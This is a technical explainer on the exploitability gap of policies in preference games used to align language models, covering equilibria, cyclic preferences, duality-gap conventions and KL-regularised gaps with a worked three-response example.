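# The exploitability gap: measuring how far a policy is from the equilibrium of a preference game

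## Preference games and their equilibrium

A preference game is a two-player game scored by judgements of which of two things is better. Researchers use it mostly for language models, because people find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to grade either one. Each player submits a model, both models answer the same prompts, and a judge picks the better answer to each. A player's payoff is the share of comparisons its model wins. Every such game has an equilibrium, which is a model that no opponent beats more than half the time. This model may vary its answers at random. A model's exploitability gap is how far its win rate falls below one half against the opponent that beats it most often.

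### Policies and payoffs

A prompt, x, is the text that a model replies to, and a response, y, is one complete reply. A policy π assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses, and π(y | x) is the probability of response y to prompt x. A language model with fixed decoding settings (which control how randomly it picks each next word) is a policy. A rule that always gives the same sentence is also a policy, as is a rule that tosses a coin to choose which of two models replies.

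The payoffs come from preference probabilities. P(y ≻ y' | x) is the probability that the judge prefers response y to response y' for prompt x. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, read this number as the chance that a randomly chosen human prefers y. The judge can be a panel of people, a model trained on people's choices, or a language model with instructions to pick the better of two answers. Averaging over a distribution ρ of prompts gives the expected preference between two policies:

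The probability that policy π is preferred to policy π' is P(π ≻ π') = E[ P(y ≻ y' | x) ], where x is drawn from ρ, y from π(· | x) and y' from π'(· | x).

In practice, we draw a prompt and one response to it from each policy, then show the judge both responses. We repeat this many times and count how often π wins.

If ties count as half a win for each side, then P(y ≻ y' | x) + P(y' ≻ y | x) = 1, and a response compared with itself scores one half. The same holds after averaging over prompts and responses, so P(π ≻ π') + P(π' ≻ π) = 1. The game is therefore constant-sum, since whatever one player gains the other loses. It is also symmetric, because both players choose from the same policies and a policy's payoff against another does not depend on which player chose it.

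### Why the value is one half

The value of a game is the payoff that a player can guarantee by optimal play. If the first player must announce a policy and the second may react to it, the first player can secure max_π min_π' P(π ≻ π'). If the second player announces first, the first player gets min_π' max_π P(π ≻ π'), which is at least as much because the first player can now react to the second's policy. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 gives conditions under which the two payoffs are equal. Each player's set of policies must be compact and convex (roughly, it includes its own limits and all mixtures of its policies), and the payoff must be continuous, concave in the first player's policy and convex in the second's. These conditions hold when there are finitely many possible responses and no restriction on policies, since P(π ≻ π') is linear in each policy.

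Call the common number v. Swapping the two policies inside the payoff gives

v = min_π' max_π P(π ≻ π')
= min_π' max_π [1 − P(π' ≻ π)]
= 1 − max_π' min_π P(π' ≻ π)
= 1 − v,

so v = 1/2. A policy that secures this much wins at least half the time, on average, against every opponent, and that is the definition of an equilibrium policy. When both players submit one, neither can gain by switching, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium. Some authors score a win as 1 and a loss as −1; on that scale the value is zero, and the game is otherwise the same.

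The proof requires that players can randomize. In rock-paper-scissors, any single move can be beaten, and only playing all three with equal probability guarantees an average score of one half. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume a convex class of policies for the same reason. The policies that one neural network can express need not form a convex class. Choosing between two trained models by coin toss is a policy, but there may be no single setting of the network's weights that reproduces it.

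A best response to a fixed policy π is an opponent policy with the highest payoff against π. At each prompt, an opponent's payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of its individual responses, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. There is therefore always a best response that gives one fixed response to each prompt, and checking whether π is an equilibrium policy only requires testing it against single responses. Each prompt can also be checked separately. If some opponent beats π at one prompt that ρ can produce, another opponent could use the same winning response there and copy π everywhere else, where it would score exactly one half. Its average payoff would then exceed one half. An unrestricted equilibrium policy is therefore one that no opponent can beat at any prompt that ρ can produce.

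### Cyclic preferences

Developers usually train language models on preferences with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They fit a reward model, which gives each response a single score r(y), and then train the policy towards high scores. The Bradley–Terry model is the standard way to relate scores to choices, with P(y ≻ y') = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y') − r(y))). If every judge's preferences could be described by such scores, the response with the highest score in each judge's game would beat all others, and always giving it would be an equilibrium policy.

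A population's preferences can be circular even when each person's preferences are consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the Condorcet paradox. A third of the population ranks three responses in the order 1, 2, 3, another third ranks them 2, 3, 1, and the last third ranks them 3, 1, 2. Two thirds then prefer response 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. Whether individuals also have circular preferences is less settled. Swamy and colleagues cite a 1969 study by Amos Tversky as evidence that they do, while Munos and colleagues call the question a subject of longstanding research and take no side.

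No score can represent a cycle, because r(1) > r(2), r(2) > r(3) and r(3) > r(1) cannot all hold. This is true whatever formula is used. Liu and colleagues require only that the majority's favourite in each pair get the higher score, and prove that, if no pair ties exactly, such scores exist if and only if there is no cycle. When there is no cycle, some response beats all the others, so the scores can be built by giving that response the top score, setting it aside, and repeating with the rest.

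Bradley–Terry scores can rank every pair of responses correctly and still give the wrong probabilities. Suppose the judge prefers the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the first to the third, each with probability 0.6. These preferences contain no cycle, so scores can match their order. But Bradley–Terry multiplies odds along a chain. The first two preferences each have odds of 1.5 to 1, so the third would have odds of 2.25 to 1, or a probability of about 0.69 instead of 0.6.

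How often cycles occur depends heavily on assumptions about the raters. With three responses, Liu and colleagues found by simulation that about 6% of the possible mixes of rankings in a population produce a cycle. They also prove that if at least three raters draw their rankings independently at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The proof allows rankings to favour some responses, as long as the favouritism stays bounded. These assumptions poorly describe a prompt with one right answer and many wrong ones, where raters would mostly agree.

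A cycle among responses also need not affect the equilibrium if another response beats them all. In another of their examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats them with probabilities 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51, so the only equilibrium policy always gives the fourth. A response that beats every other is called a Condorcet winner. When no pair ties exactly, an equilibrium policy gives a single response if and only if a Condorcet winner exists. The winner gets all the probability even if it beats each of the others only 51% of the time.

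### The running example

The smallest interesting game has one prompt and three responses, A, B and C, with P(A ≻ B) = 0.8, P(B ≻ C) = 0.7 and P(C ≻ A) = 0.6. Each entry below is the probability that the response on the left wins.

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Every response loses to one of the others, so no fixed response is an equilibrium policy. The policy that plays A, B and C with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 is one. Its payoffs are

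against A: 1/3 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.2 + 1/2 × 0.6 = 0.5
against B: 1/3 × 0.8 + 1/6 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 0.3 = 0.5
against C: 1/3 × 0.4 + 1/6 × 0.7 + 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.5

and since it holds every single response to a half, it holds every mixture to a half too.

It is also the only equilibrium policy. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of A, B and C. Scoring at least one half against A requires 0.1c ≥ 0.3b, because C beats A by a margin of 0.1 over one half and B loses to A by 0.3. Similarly, the condition against B is 0.3a ≥ 0.2c, and the condition against C is 0.2b ≥ 0.1a. Together these give b ≥ a/2 ≥ c/3 ≥ b, so all three conditions are equalities. Hence a = 2b and c = 3b, and since the probabilities sum to one, b = 1/6.

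The equilibrium puts the most weight on C, even though A has the highest average win rate. Against a response drawn uniformly from the three, A wins 57% of the time and B and C win 47% each. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores reproduce each response's average win rate against the policy that generated the training data. A reward model fitted to uniform data would therefore give A the highest score, and training towards that score would produce a policy that always gives A and loses to C 60% of the time. If the data come from the equilibrium policy instead, all three responses win exactly half their comparisons and get equal scores.

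A consistent ranking of the three responses can agree with at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so if every rater ranks consistently, the three probabilities sum to at most 2. Here they sum to 2.1, so at least one rater in ten would have to give circular answers. A trained judge that scores each pair separately is not bound by this limit. The game's mathematics is the same whether the probabilities come from raters or a judge.

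### Where the idea comes from

Swamy and colleagues trace the equilibrium of a preference game to social choice theory, the study of how groups should decide, and to work by Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) introduced it to machine learning and named it the von Neumann winner. The paper studies a learner, such as a search engine, that repeatedly tries two options and observes only which one the user preferred. Most earlier work on this problem had assumed a Condorcet winner. But when Dudík and colleagues drew sets of options from 136 ways of ranking search results, with clicks from simulated users, Condorcet winners quickly became rarer as the sets grew. A von Neumann winner always existed, and in over a million sampled games it never mixed more than five options. In the vast majority of those games, it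 used one or three.

They also argued that the equilibrium is a better target than the highest average win rate, because adding copies of an existing option changes that rate. In the running example, adding two exact copies of C makes B the response with the highest average win rate, at 56%, while A drops to 50%. The equilibrium changes only by splitting C's half of the probability among the three copies.

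Munos and colleagues applied the idea to language models in a paper first posted in December 2023. Their method, Nash learning from human feedback, replaces the reward model with a preference model that compares two responses, then trains a policy towards the equilibrium of the resulting game.

### The reference policy and KL divergence

Developers usually limit how far training moves a model. They fix a reference policy, π_ref, usually the model before preference training, and penalise departures from it. Munos and colleagues give two reasons: the judge may be more accurate on the kind of response that the reference policy produces, and the reference policy may be known to be safe.

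The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For one prompt it is

KL(π, π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ],

and for a distribution of prompts it is the average of this over prompts. To put it in words, draw a response from π, ask how many times likelier it was under π than under π_ref, take the natural logarithm, and average over many draws. The unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if π ever gives a response that π_ref never gives. The order of the two policies matters.

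If the reference policy plays A, B and C with probability 1/3 each, a policy that always plays A has a divergence of log 3, or about 1.10 nats, from the reference, because it makes A three times as likely. The equilibrium policy of the running example has a divergence of only about 0.09 nats from the same reference. The divergence of the uniform policy from the one that always plays A is infinite, because the uniform policy sometimes plays B and C and the other never does.

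## Defining the gap and fixing what it is measured against

The exploitability gap of a policy π is the amount by which its payoff falls below one half against a best response:

gap(π) = 1/2 − min_π' P(π ≻ π').

The minimum is taken over every policy, so the opponent can answer each prompt in whatever way lowers π's win rate most. Because P(π ≻ π') = 1 − P(π' ≻ π), the gap also equals max_π' P(π' ≻ π) − 1/2, the amount by which the best response's win rate exceeds one half. A policy with a gap of 0.1 loses 60% of its comparisons with its worst-case opponent.

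The gap lies between 0 and 1/2. It is never negative, because the opponent can always submit a copy of π and score one half. It reaches 1/2 only if every prompt has some response that is certain to beat whatever π produces. The gap is zero exactly when π wins at least half the time against every opponent, which is the condition for π to be an equilibrium policy. Since the value of the game is one half, the gap is the guaranteed payoff that a player gives up by submitting π instead of an equilibrium policy.

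### Names and the factor of two

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, call this quantity the worst-case suboptimality and give "exploitability gap" as another name for suboptimality. Their version includes a penalty for departing from a reference policy, which the definition above leaves out. Many other papers on learning from preferences use the duality gap: the best payoff attainable against π, minus the worst payoff to which an opponent can hold π. In a symmetric preference game it is twice as large:

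max_π1 P(π1 ≻ π) − min_π2 P(π ≻ π2) = [1/2 + gap(π)] − [1/2 − gap(π)] = 2 gap(π).

Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove the same relation for the game with a penalty.

The doubling makes more sense in games whose two players have different roles. A candidate solution in such a game is a pair of strategies, so a measure of its quality has to count what each player could gain by switching. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library of games for machine-learning research, calls the sum of these gains NashConv. If both players of a preference game submit π, each can gain gap(π) by switching to a best response, so NashConv is 2 gap(π). *OpenSpiel* defines exploitability as NashConv divided by the number of players, which here equals gap(π).

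Papers differ on whether exploitability is the full NashConv sum or half of it. *RSD-Poker* (2026) states that its exploitability is half of NashConv, but *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) uses the same word for the undivided sum. *ApproxED* (2023) likewise equates exploitability with the duality gap in two-player constant-sum games. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), which reproduces published poker results, notes that the original works may use either measure and puts everything on the halved scale. Scoring a win as 1 and a loss as −1 stretches payoffs by another factor of two.

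| Measure | Multiple of the gap | Value when the gap is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case suboptimality; exploitability in *OpenSpiel* and *RSD-Poker* | 1 | 0.1 |
| Duality gap; NashConv; exploitability in *ApproxED* | 2 | 0.2 |
| Duality gap with wins scored 1 and losses −1 | 4 | 0.4 |

Definitions of an approximate equilibrium differ in the same way. In game theory, an ε-equilibrium is usually a set of strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by switching. When both players of a preference game submit π, this means gap(π) ≤ ε, which is how Tiapkin and colleagues use ε. But *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) and *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) call π an ε-approximate Nash policy when its duality gap is at most ε. Without penalties, a policy that qualifies at ε = 0.1 may lose to its worst-case opponent up to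 60% of the time if ε limits the gap, but only up to 55% if ε limits the duality gap.

### One response per prompt

Without a penalty, some best response always gives a single response to each prompt. For each x, that is the response y with the highest P(y ≻ π | x), the probability that y beats a response drawn from π. Averaging over prompts gives

gap(π) = E[ max_y P(y ≻ π | x) ] − 1/2, where x is drawn from ρ.

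Hosseini and colleagues work with one prompt at a time, where the duality gap is 2 max_y P(y ≻ π | x) − 1. With a penalty, a best response generally spreads its probability over many responses, and the formula no longer holds.

The maximum is taken at each prompt before averaging, so the overall gap is the average of the per-prompt gaps. None of these is negative, so doing well at one prompt cannot make up for doing badly at another. Suppose half the prompts concern history and half concern chemistry. One rival model beats π 70% of the time on history and 30% on chemistry, while another does the reverse. Each rival wins half its comparisons overall, so a table of win rates would show π tied with both. But an opponent that copies the stronger rival on each subject wins 70% of the time, so the gap is at least 0.2.

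The running example has one prompt, so computing the gap means finding the largest of three win rates. Each row below is a policy, and the middle columns give the win rate of each fixed response against it.

| Policy | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.567 | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.067 |
| Always A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Always B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
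| Always C | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Equilibrium (1/3, 1/6, 1/2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A policy with a smaller gap does not always win a direct comparison against one with a larger gap. Always playing A has half the gap of always playing C, yet C beats A 60% of the time. The uniform policy has an even smaller gap, but it loses to A.

The three fixed responses have an average gap of 0.2, and the uniform policy that mixes them has a gap a third of that size. In general, the gap of a mixture is at most the weighted average of the gaps of its parts, because a single opponent must face the whole mixture, while each part alone would face the opponent that beats it best. This property is called convexity, and *ApproxED* proves it for every two-player constant-sum matrix game. Hosseini and colleagues use it to analyse a method that draws a random set of responses from a model, finds the equilibrium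 of the game among them, and plays that equilibrium. They bound the gap for a typical random set, and convexity turns this into a bound for the policy that draws a new set each time.

### Closeness in payoff and closeness in policy

A small gap means that π does nearly as well as an equilibrium policy in the worst case. Whether π also resembles an equilibrium policy in what it writes is a separate matter. The usual measure of resemblance here is the total variation distance, which for one prompt is

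TV(π, π') = 1/2 Σ_y | π(y | x) − π'(y | x) |.

This is the amount of probability that must move between responses to turn one policy into the other. It is zero for identical policies and one for policies that have no responses in common.

The gaps of two policies differ by at most the total variation distance between them, averaged over prompts. The payoff of an opponent's response y against π is the average of P(y ≻ y' | x) over responses y' drawn from π. Since these probabilities all lie between zero and one, moving an amount t of probability from some responses to others changes the average by at most t. Every opponent's payoff therefore changes by at most t, and so does the highest payoff.

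In rock-paper-scissors, moving a policy a distance t away from the equilibrium can raise the gap by t. A player who plays rock with probability 1/3 + t and scissors with probability 1/3 − t is at distance t, and an opponent who always plays paper scores 1/2 + t against them instead of 1/2.

The bound is useful because theorems about training methods often limit the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the trained policy. Pinsker's inequality says that total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so if π* is an equilibrium policy of the game without a penalty, then

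gap(π) ≤ E[ TV(π*, π) ] ≤ √( KL(π*, π) / 2 ).

Nan and colleagues use these steps, plus a term for the penalty, to show that a policy near the equilibrium has a small gap. In the running example, the KL divergence of the equilibrium from the uniform policy is about 0.087 nats, so the uniform policy's gap is at most 0.21. The total variation distance between the two policies is 1/6, which lowers this bound to 0.17. The uniform policy's actual gap is 0.067.

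The guarantee does not hold in the other direction. If every preference probability is one half, every policy has a gap of zero, even two policies that never give the same response. In a less extreme case, the judge is indifferent between two phrasings of the same answer, and a policy can swap one for the other without changing its gap.

A policy with a tiny gap can be far from the equilibrium, even when the equilibrium is unique. Shrinking the margins of the running example tenfold makes A beat B with probability 0.53, B beat C with 0.52, and C beat A with 0.51. The equilibrium probabilities of A, B and C are still 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, because they depend only on the ratios of the margins. Always playing A now has a gap of just 0.01, but its total variation distance from the equilibrium is still 2/3. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, describes the duality gap as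 quantifying how far a policy is from the equilibrium policy, but the gap measures that distance in payoff.

### Opponents that see the response

The opponent in the definition knows π, including all its probabilities, but has to choose a response without knowing which response π has drawn. An opponent that reads the drawn response before replying can do better. At one prompt, their best payoffs are

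knowing only the policy: max_y E[ P(y ≻ y' | x) ],
seeing the response: E[ max_y P(y ≻ y' | x) ],

where y' is drawn from π in both cases. Against the uniform policy in the running example, an opponent that knows only the policy can do no better than always play A, and wins 0.567 of the time. An opponent that sees the response answers A with C, B with A, and C with B. It wins with probability 0.6, 0.8 or 0.7 depending on the draw, or 0.7 on average.

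The excess over one half is now 0.2, the weighted average that appeared above as the upper limit on the gap of a mixture. The two are equal because an opponent that has seen the response no longer faces a mixture, so π loses all the protection it gets from mixing. An opponent that sees the response wins about 68% of the time against the equilibrium policy, even though that policy's gap is zero. If π always gives the same response to a prompt, an opponent that knows the policy gains nothing from seeing the response.

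Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2026), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, build a training method around the sequential order. One model, the Leader, answers the prompt, and another, the Follower, reads both the prompt and the answer before writing its own. In a standard Stackelberg game, the second player knows only the first player's policy, but the paper deliberately lets the Follower see the actual answer. Without penalties, the Leader then gains nothing by randomising. Its payoff is the average of how well each of its responses does against a Follower that has seen it, so it may as well always give the response that does best. In the running example that response is A, which the Follower beats 60% of the time, compared with 80% for B and 70% for C.

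Pásztor and colleagues apply this to the Condorcet paradox, letting the three groups of raters differ in size. If no group is a majority and one is larger than the others, the Leader always gives the largest group's favourite, while the equilibrium policy of the ordinary game mixes all three responses. They consider such mixing undesirable in applications that need consistent and reliable answers. They also want to use the Follower to improve a draft when a user asks for another attempt. In their experiments on language models, the Follower's revisions consistently beat the responses of policies trained with rewards or Nash learning, while the Leader alone performed about as well as the Nash learning policy.

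The Leader is consistent, but it can have a weaker guarantee than the equilibrium policy. The equilibrium policy guarantees one half against any opponent that must answer without seeing its response. If the responses form a cycle and none beats all the others, no Leader can guarantee one half against a Follower. In the running example, the most it can guarantee is 0.4.

The right opponent for evaluating a model depends on how the comparison works. In an ordinary side-by-side test, both models answer without seeing each other's response, so the gap as defined here is the right measure. An evaluator who draws a response from π and then searches for one that beats it is measuring how much an opponent could win by seeing π's response first. Reporting that as the gap would make even an equilibrium policy look exploitable.

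### What the gap depends on

A policy's gap depends on the game, so the same trained model can have very different gaps in different games. The gap is meaningful only once the prompt distribution, decoding settings, judge, opponent class, and penalty are fixed.

The overall gap is an average over prompts, weighted by the prompt distribution. Suppose a policy plays the equilibrium on 90% of prompts and has a gap of 0.3 on the other 10%. Its overall gap is 0.03, but a test set of only the difficult prompts would give 0.3. Both figures are correct for their own distributions, so a reader who cares about rare but important requests would want the gap for those prompts reported separately.

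Decoding settings are part of the policy, so they affect the gap. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so it gives one fixed response to each prompt. If A, B and C were single tokens with the equilibrium probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, greedy decoding would always give C, and the gap would rise from zero to 0.2 without any change to the model's weights. Changing the temperature has a milder effect. At a temperature of 0.5, sampling squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, which gives about 0.29, 0.07 and 0.64. B then wins 54.3% of the time, so the gap is 0.043. Very high temperatures push the policy towards uniform play, whose gap is 0.067.

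Less randomness can also reduce the gap. If one response beats all the others and the model already gives it most often, greedy decoding removes the inferior alternatives and brings the gap to zero. No temperature is best for every prompt, and a gap measured at one temperature does not apply to a product that runs at another.

The judge supplies P, so a different judge defines a different game with its own equilibrium. Hosseini and colleagues define the gap by the preferences of a human population, but their method can use only an imperfect model of those preferences. A policy with no gap under that model may still have a large one under the population's actual preferences.

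The opponent class is the set of policies over which the minimum is taken. The definition above allows all policies, but Nan and colleagues, for instance, prove their results for a finite class that contains π. Removing opponents cannot raise the gap, so the gap for a restricted class is a lower bound on the unrestricted gap, and a value of zero no longer shows that π is an equilibrium policy. If the class also excludes π, the result can be negative. For example, always playing A has a gap of −0.3 when measured against B alone. Training an opponent instead of computing an exact best response also restricts the class in effect, because training may miss the strongest opponent. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) uses trained opponents in this way for large games.

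The penalty changes each player's objective from win rate alone to win rate weighed against departure from the reference policy. A policy that is in equilibrium in the penalised game may therefore still lose more than half the time to an opponent that ignores the penalty. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) defines two duality gaps, one for the original game and one for the penalised game. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) objects that methods relying on a penalty are unavoidably biased when judged by the duality gap of the original game.

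## The gap when departures from a reference model are penalised

Many training methods for preference games penalise each player for moving away from the reference policy. The papers that propose these methods often measure the regularised gap, which is the exploitability gap of the game with this penalty included. It is easier to analyse than the plain gap because the worst-case opponent has an exact formula, but it can be almost zero even when some response beats the policy in every comparison.

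### The penalised payoff

The penalised payoff of π against π' is

P_β(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − β KL(π, π_ref) + β KL(π', π_ref).

For every nat by which a player's policy diverges from the reference policy, that player loses β from its payoff and the other player gains β. At β = 0.01, one nat of divergence lowers the payoff as much as losing one percentage point of win rate. The penalty excludes responses that the reference policy never gives, because using one would make it infinite.

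Each player's penalty is added to the other player's payoff, so P_β(π ≻ π') + P_β(π' ≻ π) = 1, and a policy still scores one half against a copy of itself. KL divergence is convex in its first argument, so the payoff is concave in π and convex in π', as the minimax theorem requires. As before, swapping the players gives v = 1 − v, so the value of the game is still one half.

The plain game can have many equilibrium policies, but Munos and colleagues prove that the penalised game has exactly one. If two different policies, π1 and π2, were both equilibria, each would score at least one half against the other. The two scores sum to one, so both would be exactly one half. Now consider a third policy that follows π1 or π2 with equal probability. Its win rate against π1 would be the average of theirs, but its penalty would be smaller than the average of theirs, because KL divergence is strictly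 convex. It would therefore score more than one half against π1, so π1 could not be an equilibrium.

The argument works for any preferences and any positive β. For example, if the judge is indifferent between all responses, every policy is an equilibrium of the plain game, but only the reference policy is an equilibrium of the penalised game.

### A formula for the best response

To find the best response in the penalised game, fix a policy π and a prompt, and let the opponent choose a policy μ. The part of its payoff that depends on μ is

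P(μ ≻ π) − β KL(μ, π_ref) = Σ_y μ(y) [ P(y ≻ π) − β log( μ(y) / π_ref(y) ) ].

Now define a policy ν by

ν(y) = π_ref(y) exp( P(y ≻ π) / β ) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp( P(y ≻ π) / β ).

Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

P(y ≻ π) = β log( ν(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z.

When this replaces P(y ≻ π) in the sum, the terms in π_ref cancel:

P(μ ≻ π) − β KL(μ, π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(μ, ν).

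Only the last term depends on μ. It is zero when μ = ν and lowers the payoff otherwise, so ν is the only best response.

The best response to π multiplies the reference policy's probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with that response's win rate against π. If two responses' win rates differ by 0.1, their relative odds change by a factor of about 2.7 at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.01.

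Against a fixed opponent, a response's win rate acts like a reward. Zhou and colleagues therefore take their formula for the best response from reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the same formula, with a reward in place of the win rate, gives the policy that maximises reward under a KL penalty. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) uses a best response of the same form for games with several moves.

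An equilibrium policy is its own best response, so it satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( P(y ≻ π) / β ),

where ∝ means "proportional to". Zhou and colleagues call the solution a quantal response equilibrium, as do Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*. The term comes from work by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey in 1995 on players who choose better options more often, but not always.

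This equilibrium gives some probability to inferior responses even when one response beats all the others. Suppose there are two responses, the reference policy gives each half the time, and the judge prefers the first with probability 0.6. Whatever π is, the first response's win rate against it is 0.1 higher than the second's. At β = 0.1, the equilibrium policy therefore favours the first response by odds of e to 1 and gives it only 73% of the time, whereas in the plain game it would always give that response.

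### Two exact expressions for the regularised gap

The regularised gap is the amount by which the best response's penalised payoff exceeds one half:

gap_β(π) = max_μ P_β(μ ≻ π) − 1/2.

The best response earns β log Z, plus the β KL(π, π_ref) that π pays. Subtracting one half and moving it inside the exponential gives the log-average formula:

gap_β(π) = β KL(π, π_ref) + β log E[ exp( (P(y ≻ π) − 1/2) / β ) ], where y is drawn from π_ref.

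There is a shorter expression. The payoff of any opponent μ is the best response's payoff less β KL(μ, ν), so

P_β(μ ≻ π) = 1/2 + gap_β(π) − β KL(μ, ν).

If the opponent submits a copy of π, the left side is one half. What remains is the KL identity:

gap_β(π) = β KL(π, ν).

The regularised gap is therefore β times the divergence of a policy from its own worst-case opponent. When there are many prompts, both expressions apply to each prompt separately, and the gap is the average of the results. The log-average formula therefore takes the logarithm at each prompt before averaging over prompts.

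*Beyond Pessimism* (2026) gives the KL identity as a lemma for KL-penalised games. Tiapkin and colleagues also use the identity, although their lemma states only that the gap is at least β KL(π, ν). The two quantities are equal because the formula for ν gives every response in the game a positive probability, so the constraint that probabilities can't be negative doesn't bind at the optimum.

Tiapkin and colleagues also write the gap in terms of costs. They define

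V(π; μ) = P(μ ≻ π) + β KL(π, π_ref),

which is how often π loses to a competitor μ, plus the penalty that π pays. V*(μ) is the lowest cost that any policy can achieve against μ. They then prove that

gap_β(π) = V(π; π) − V*(π).

V(π; π) = 1/2 + β KL(π, π_ref) is the cost of playing π against a copy of itself, and V*(π) is the cost of playing the best response to π. The difference is how much a player could lower its cost by switching to the best response while the competitor stays at π. Training can be unstable because a step that lowers the cost against the current competitor also changes the competitor for the next step, and therefore V*.

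Even with these formulas, the gap is hard to compute for a language model because Z sums over every possible text. The log-average formula needs only samples from the reference policy, but the average may depend on responses too rare to appear in those samples.

### What a small regularised gap guarantees

A policy with a tiny plain gap can be far from every equilibrium policy. The penalty rules this out. Let π* be the equilibrium of the penalised game. Its gap is zero and it is its own best response, so the payoff formula above says that any policy π scores exactly 1/2 − β KL(π, π*) against it. An opponent that submits π* therefore beats π by β KL(π, π*), and the worst-case opponent does at least as well:

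gap_β(π) ≥ β KL(π, π*).

A small regularised gap therefore means that π is similar to the equilibrium policy in both its outputs and its scores. How similar they must be depends on β. With a gap of 0.001 at β = 0.1, the divergence is at most 0.01 nats, and Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to 0.07. At β = 0.001, the same gap allows a divergence of 1 nat and a distance of up to 0.71.

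### The running example at different penalties

Let the reference policy in the running example play A, B and C with equal probability, and let π be the same uniform policy. It pays no penalty, and the win rates of A, B and C against it are 0.567, 0.467 and 0.467. At β = 0.1 the log-average formula gives

gap_β = 0.1 × log[ (e^0.667 + e^−0.333 + e^−0.333) / 3 ] = 0.1 × log 1.127 = 0.012.

The best response plays A 57.6% of the time and the other two 21.2% each. It wins 52.4% of comparisons, a gain of 0.024 over one half. Subtracting the penalty of 0.012 leaves a net gain of 0.012. At β = 0.01, the best response plays A more than 99.9% of the time, the penalty is 0.011, and the net gain is 0.056. Without a penalty, always playing A gains 0.067.

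The same calculation for three other policies gives the following gaps.

| Policy | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (the reference policy) | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.056 | 0.067 |
| Penalised equilibrium at β = 0.1 (0.437, 0.196, 0.366) | 0.040 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.022 |
| Plain equilibrium (1/3, 1/6, 1/2) | 0.087 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Always A | 1.046 | 0.133 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

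Gaps at different values of β cannot be compared. Two papers could report gaps of 0.012 at β = 0.1 and 0.056 at β = 0.01 for the same policy. The ranking of the four policies also changes with β. The uniform policy has the smallest gap at β = 1, and the plain equilibrium has the smallest at β = 0.01.

Lowering β has two opposite effects on the gap. It shrinks the policy's own penalty, β KL(π, π_ref), but it also reduces the opponent's penalty for concentrating on its best response, which raises the other term of the log-average formula. The uniform policy has no penalty, so its gap can only rise as β falls. Every response wins against the plain equilibrium with probability one half, so the equilibrium's gap is entirely penalty and shrinks in proportion to β. As β approaches zero, every policy's regularised gap approaches its plain gap, provided the reference policy gives every response nonzero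 probability.

The regularised gap can also exceed one half. At β = 1, the policy that always plays A has a gap of 1.046, nearly all of it because the policy is 1.10 nats from the reference. A large regularised gap therefore doesn't always mean that opponents' responses win often. Reporting the two terms of the log-average formula separately would show how much of the gap comes from the penalty.

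### From the regularised gap to the plain gap

To see what the regularised gap implies about the plain one, consider an opponent that always gives one response y. Its divergence from the reference policy is log(1/π_ref(y)), and its penalised payoff cannot exceed that of the best response:

P(y ≻ π) − β log(1/π_ref(y)) + β KL(π, π_ref) ≤ 1/2 + gap_β(π).

Rearranging gives a limit on how far y can beat π:

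P(y ≻ π) − 1/2 ≤ gap_β(π) + β log(1/π_ref(y)) − β KL(π, π_ref).

The bound exceeds the true margin by β log(1/ν(y)), so it is nearly exact when the best response almost always gives y. In the running example at β = 0.01, the bound on A's margin over the uniform policy is 0.056 + 0.011 = 0.067, which matches the true margin to three decimal places. At β = 0.1, the best response is more spread out and the bound is 0.122.

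There is also a limit in the other direction. The average inside the log-average formula cannot exceed its largest term, so

gap(π) ≥ gap_β(π) − β KL(π, π_ref).

The right side is the log-average term alone. At any β, it is a lower bound on the plain gap.

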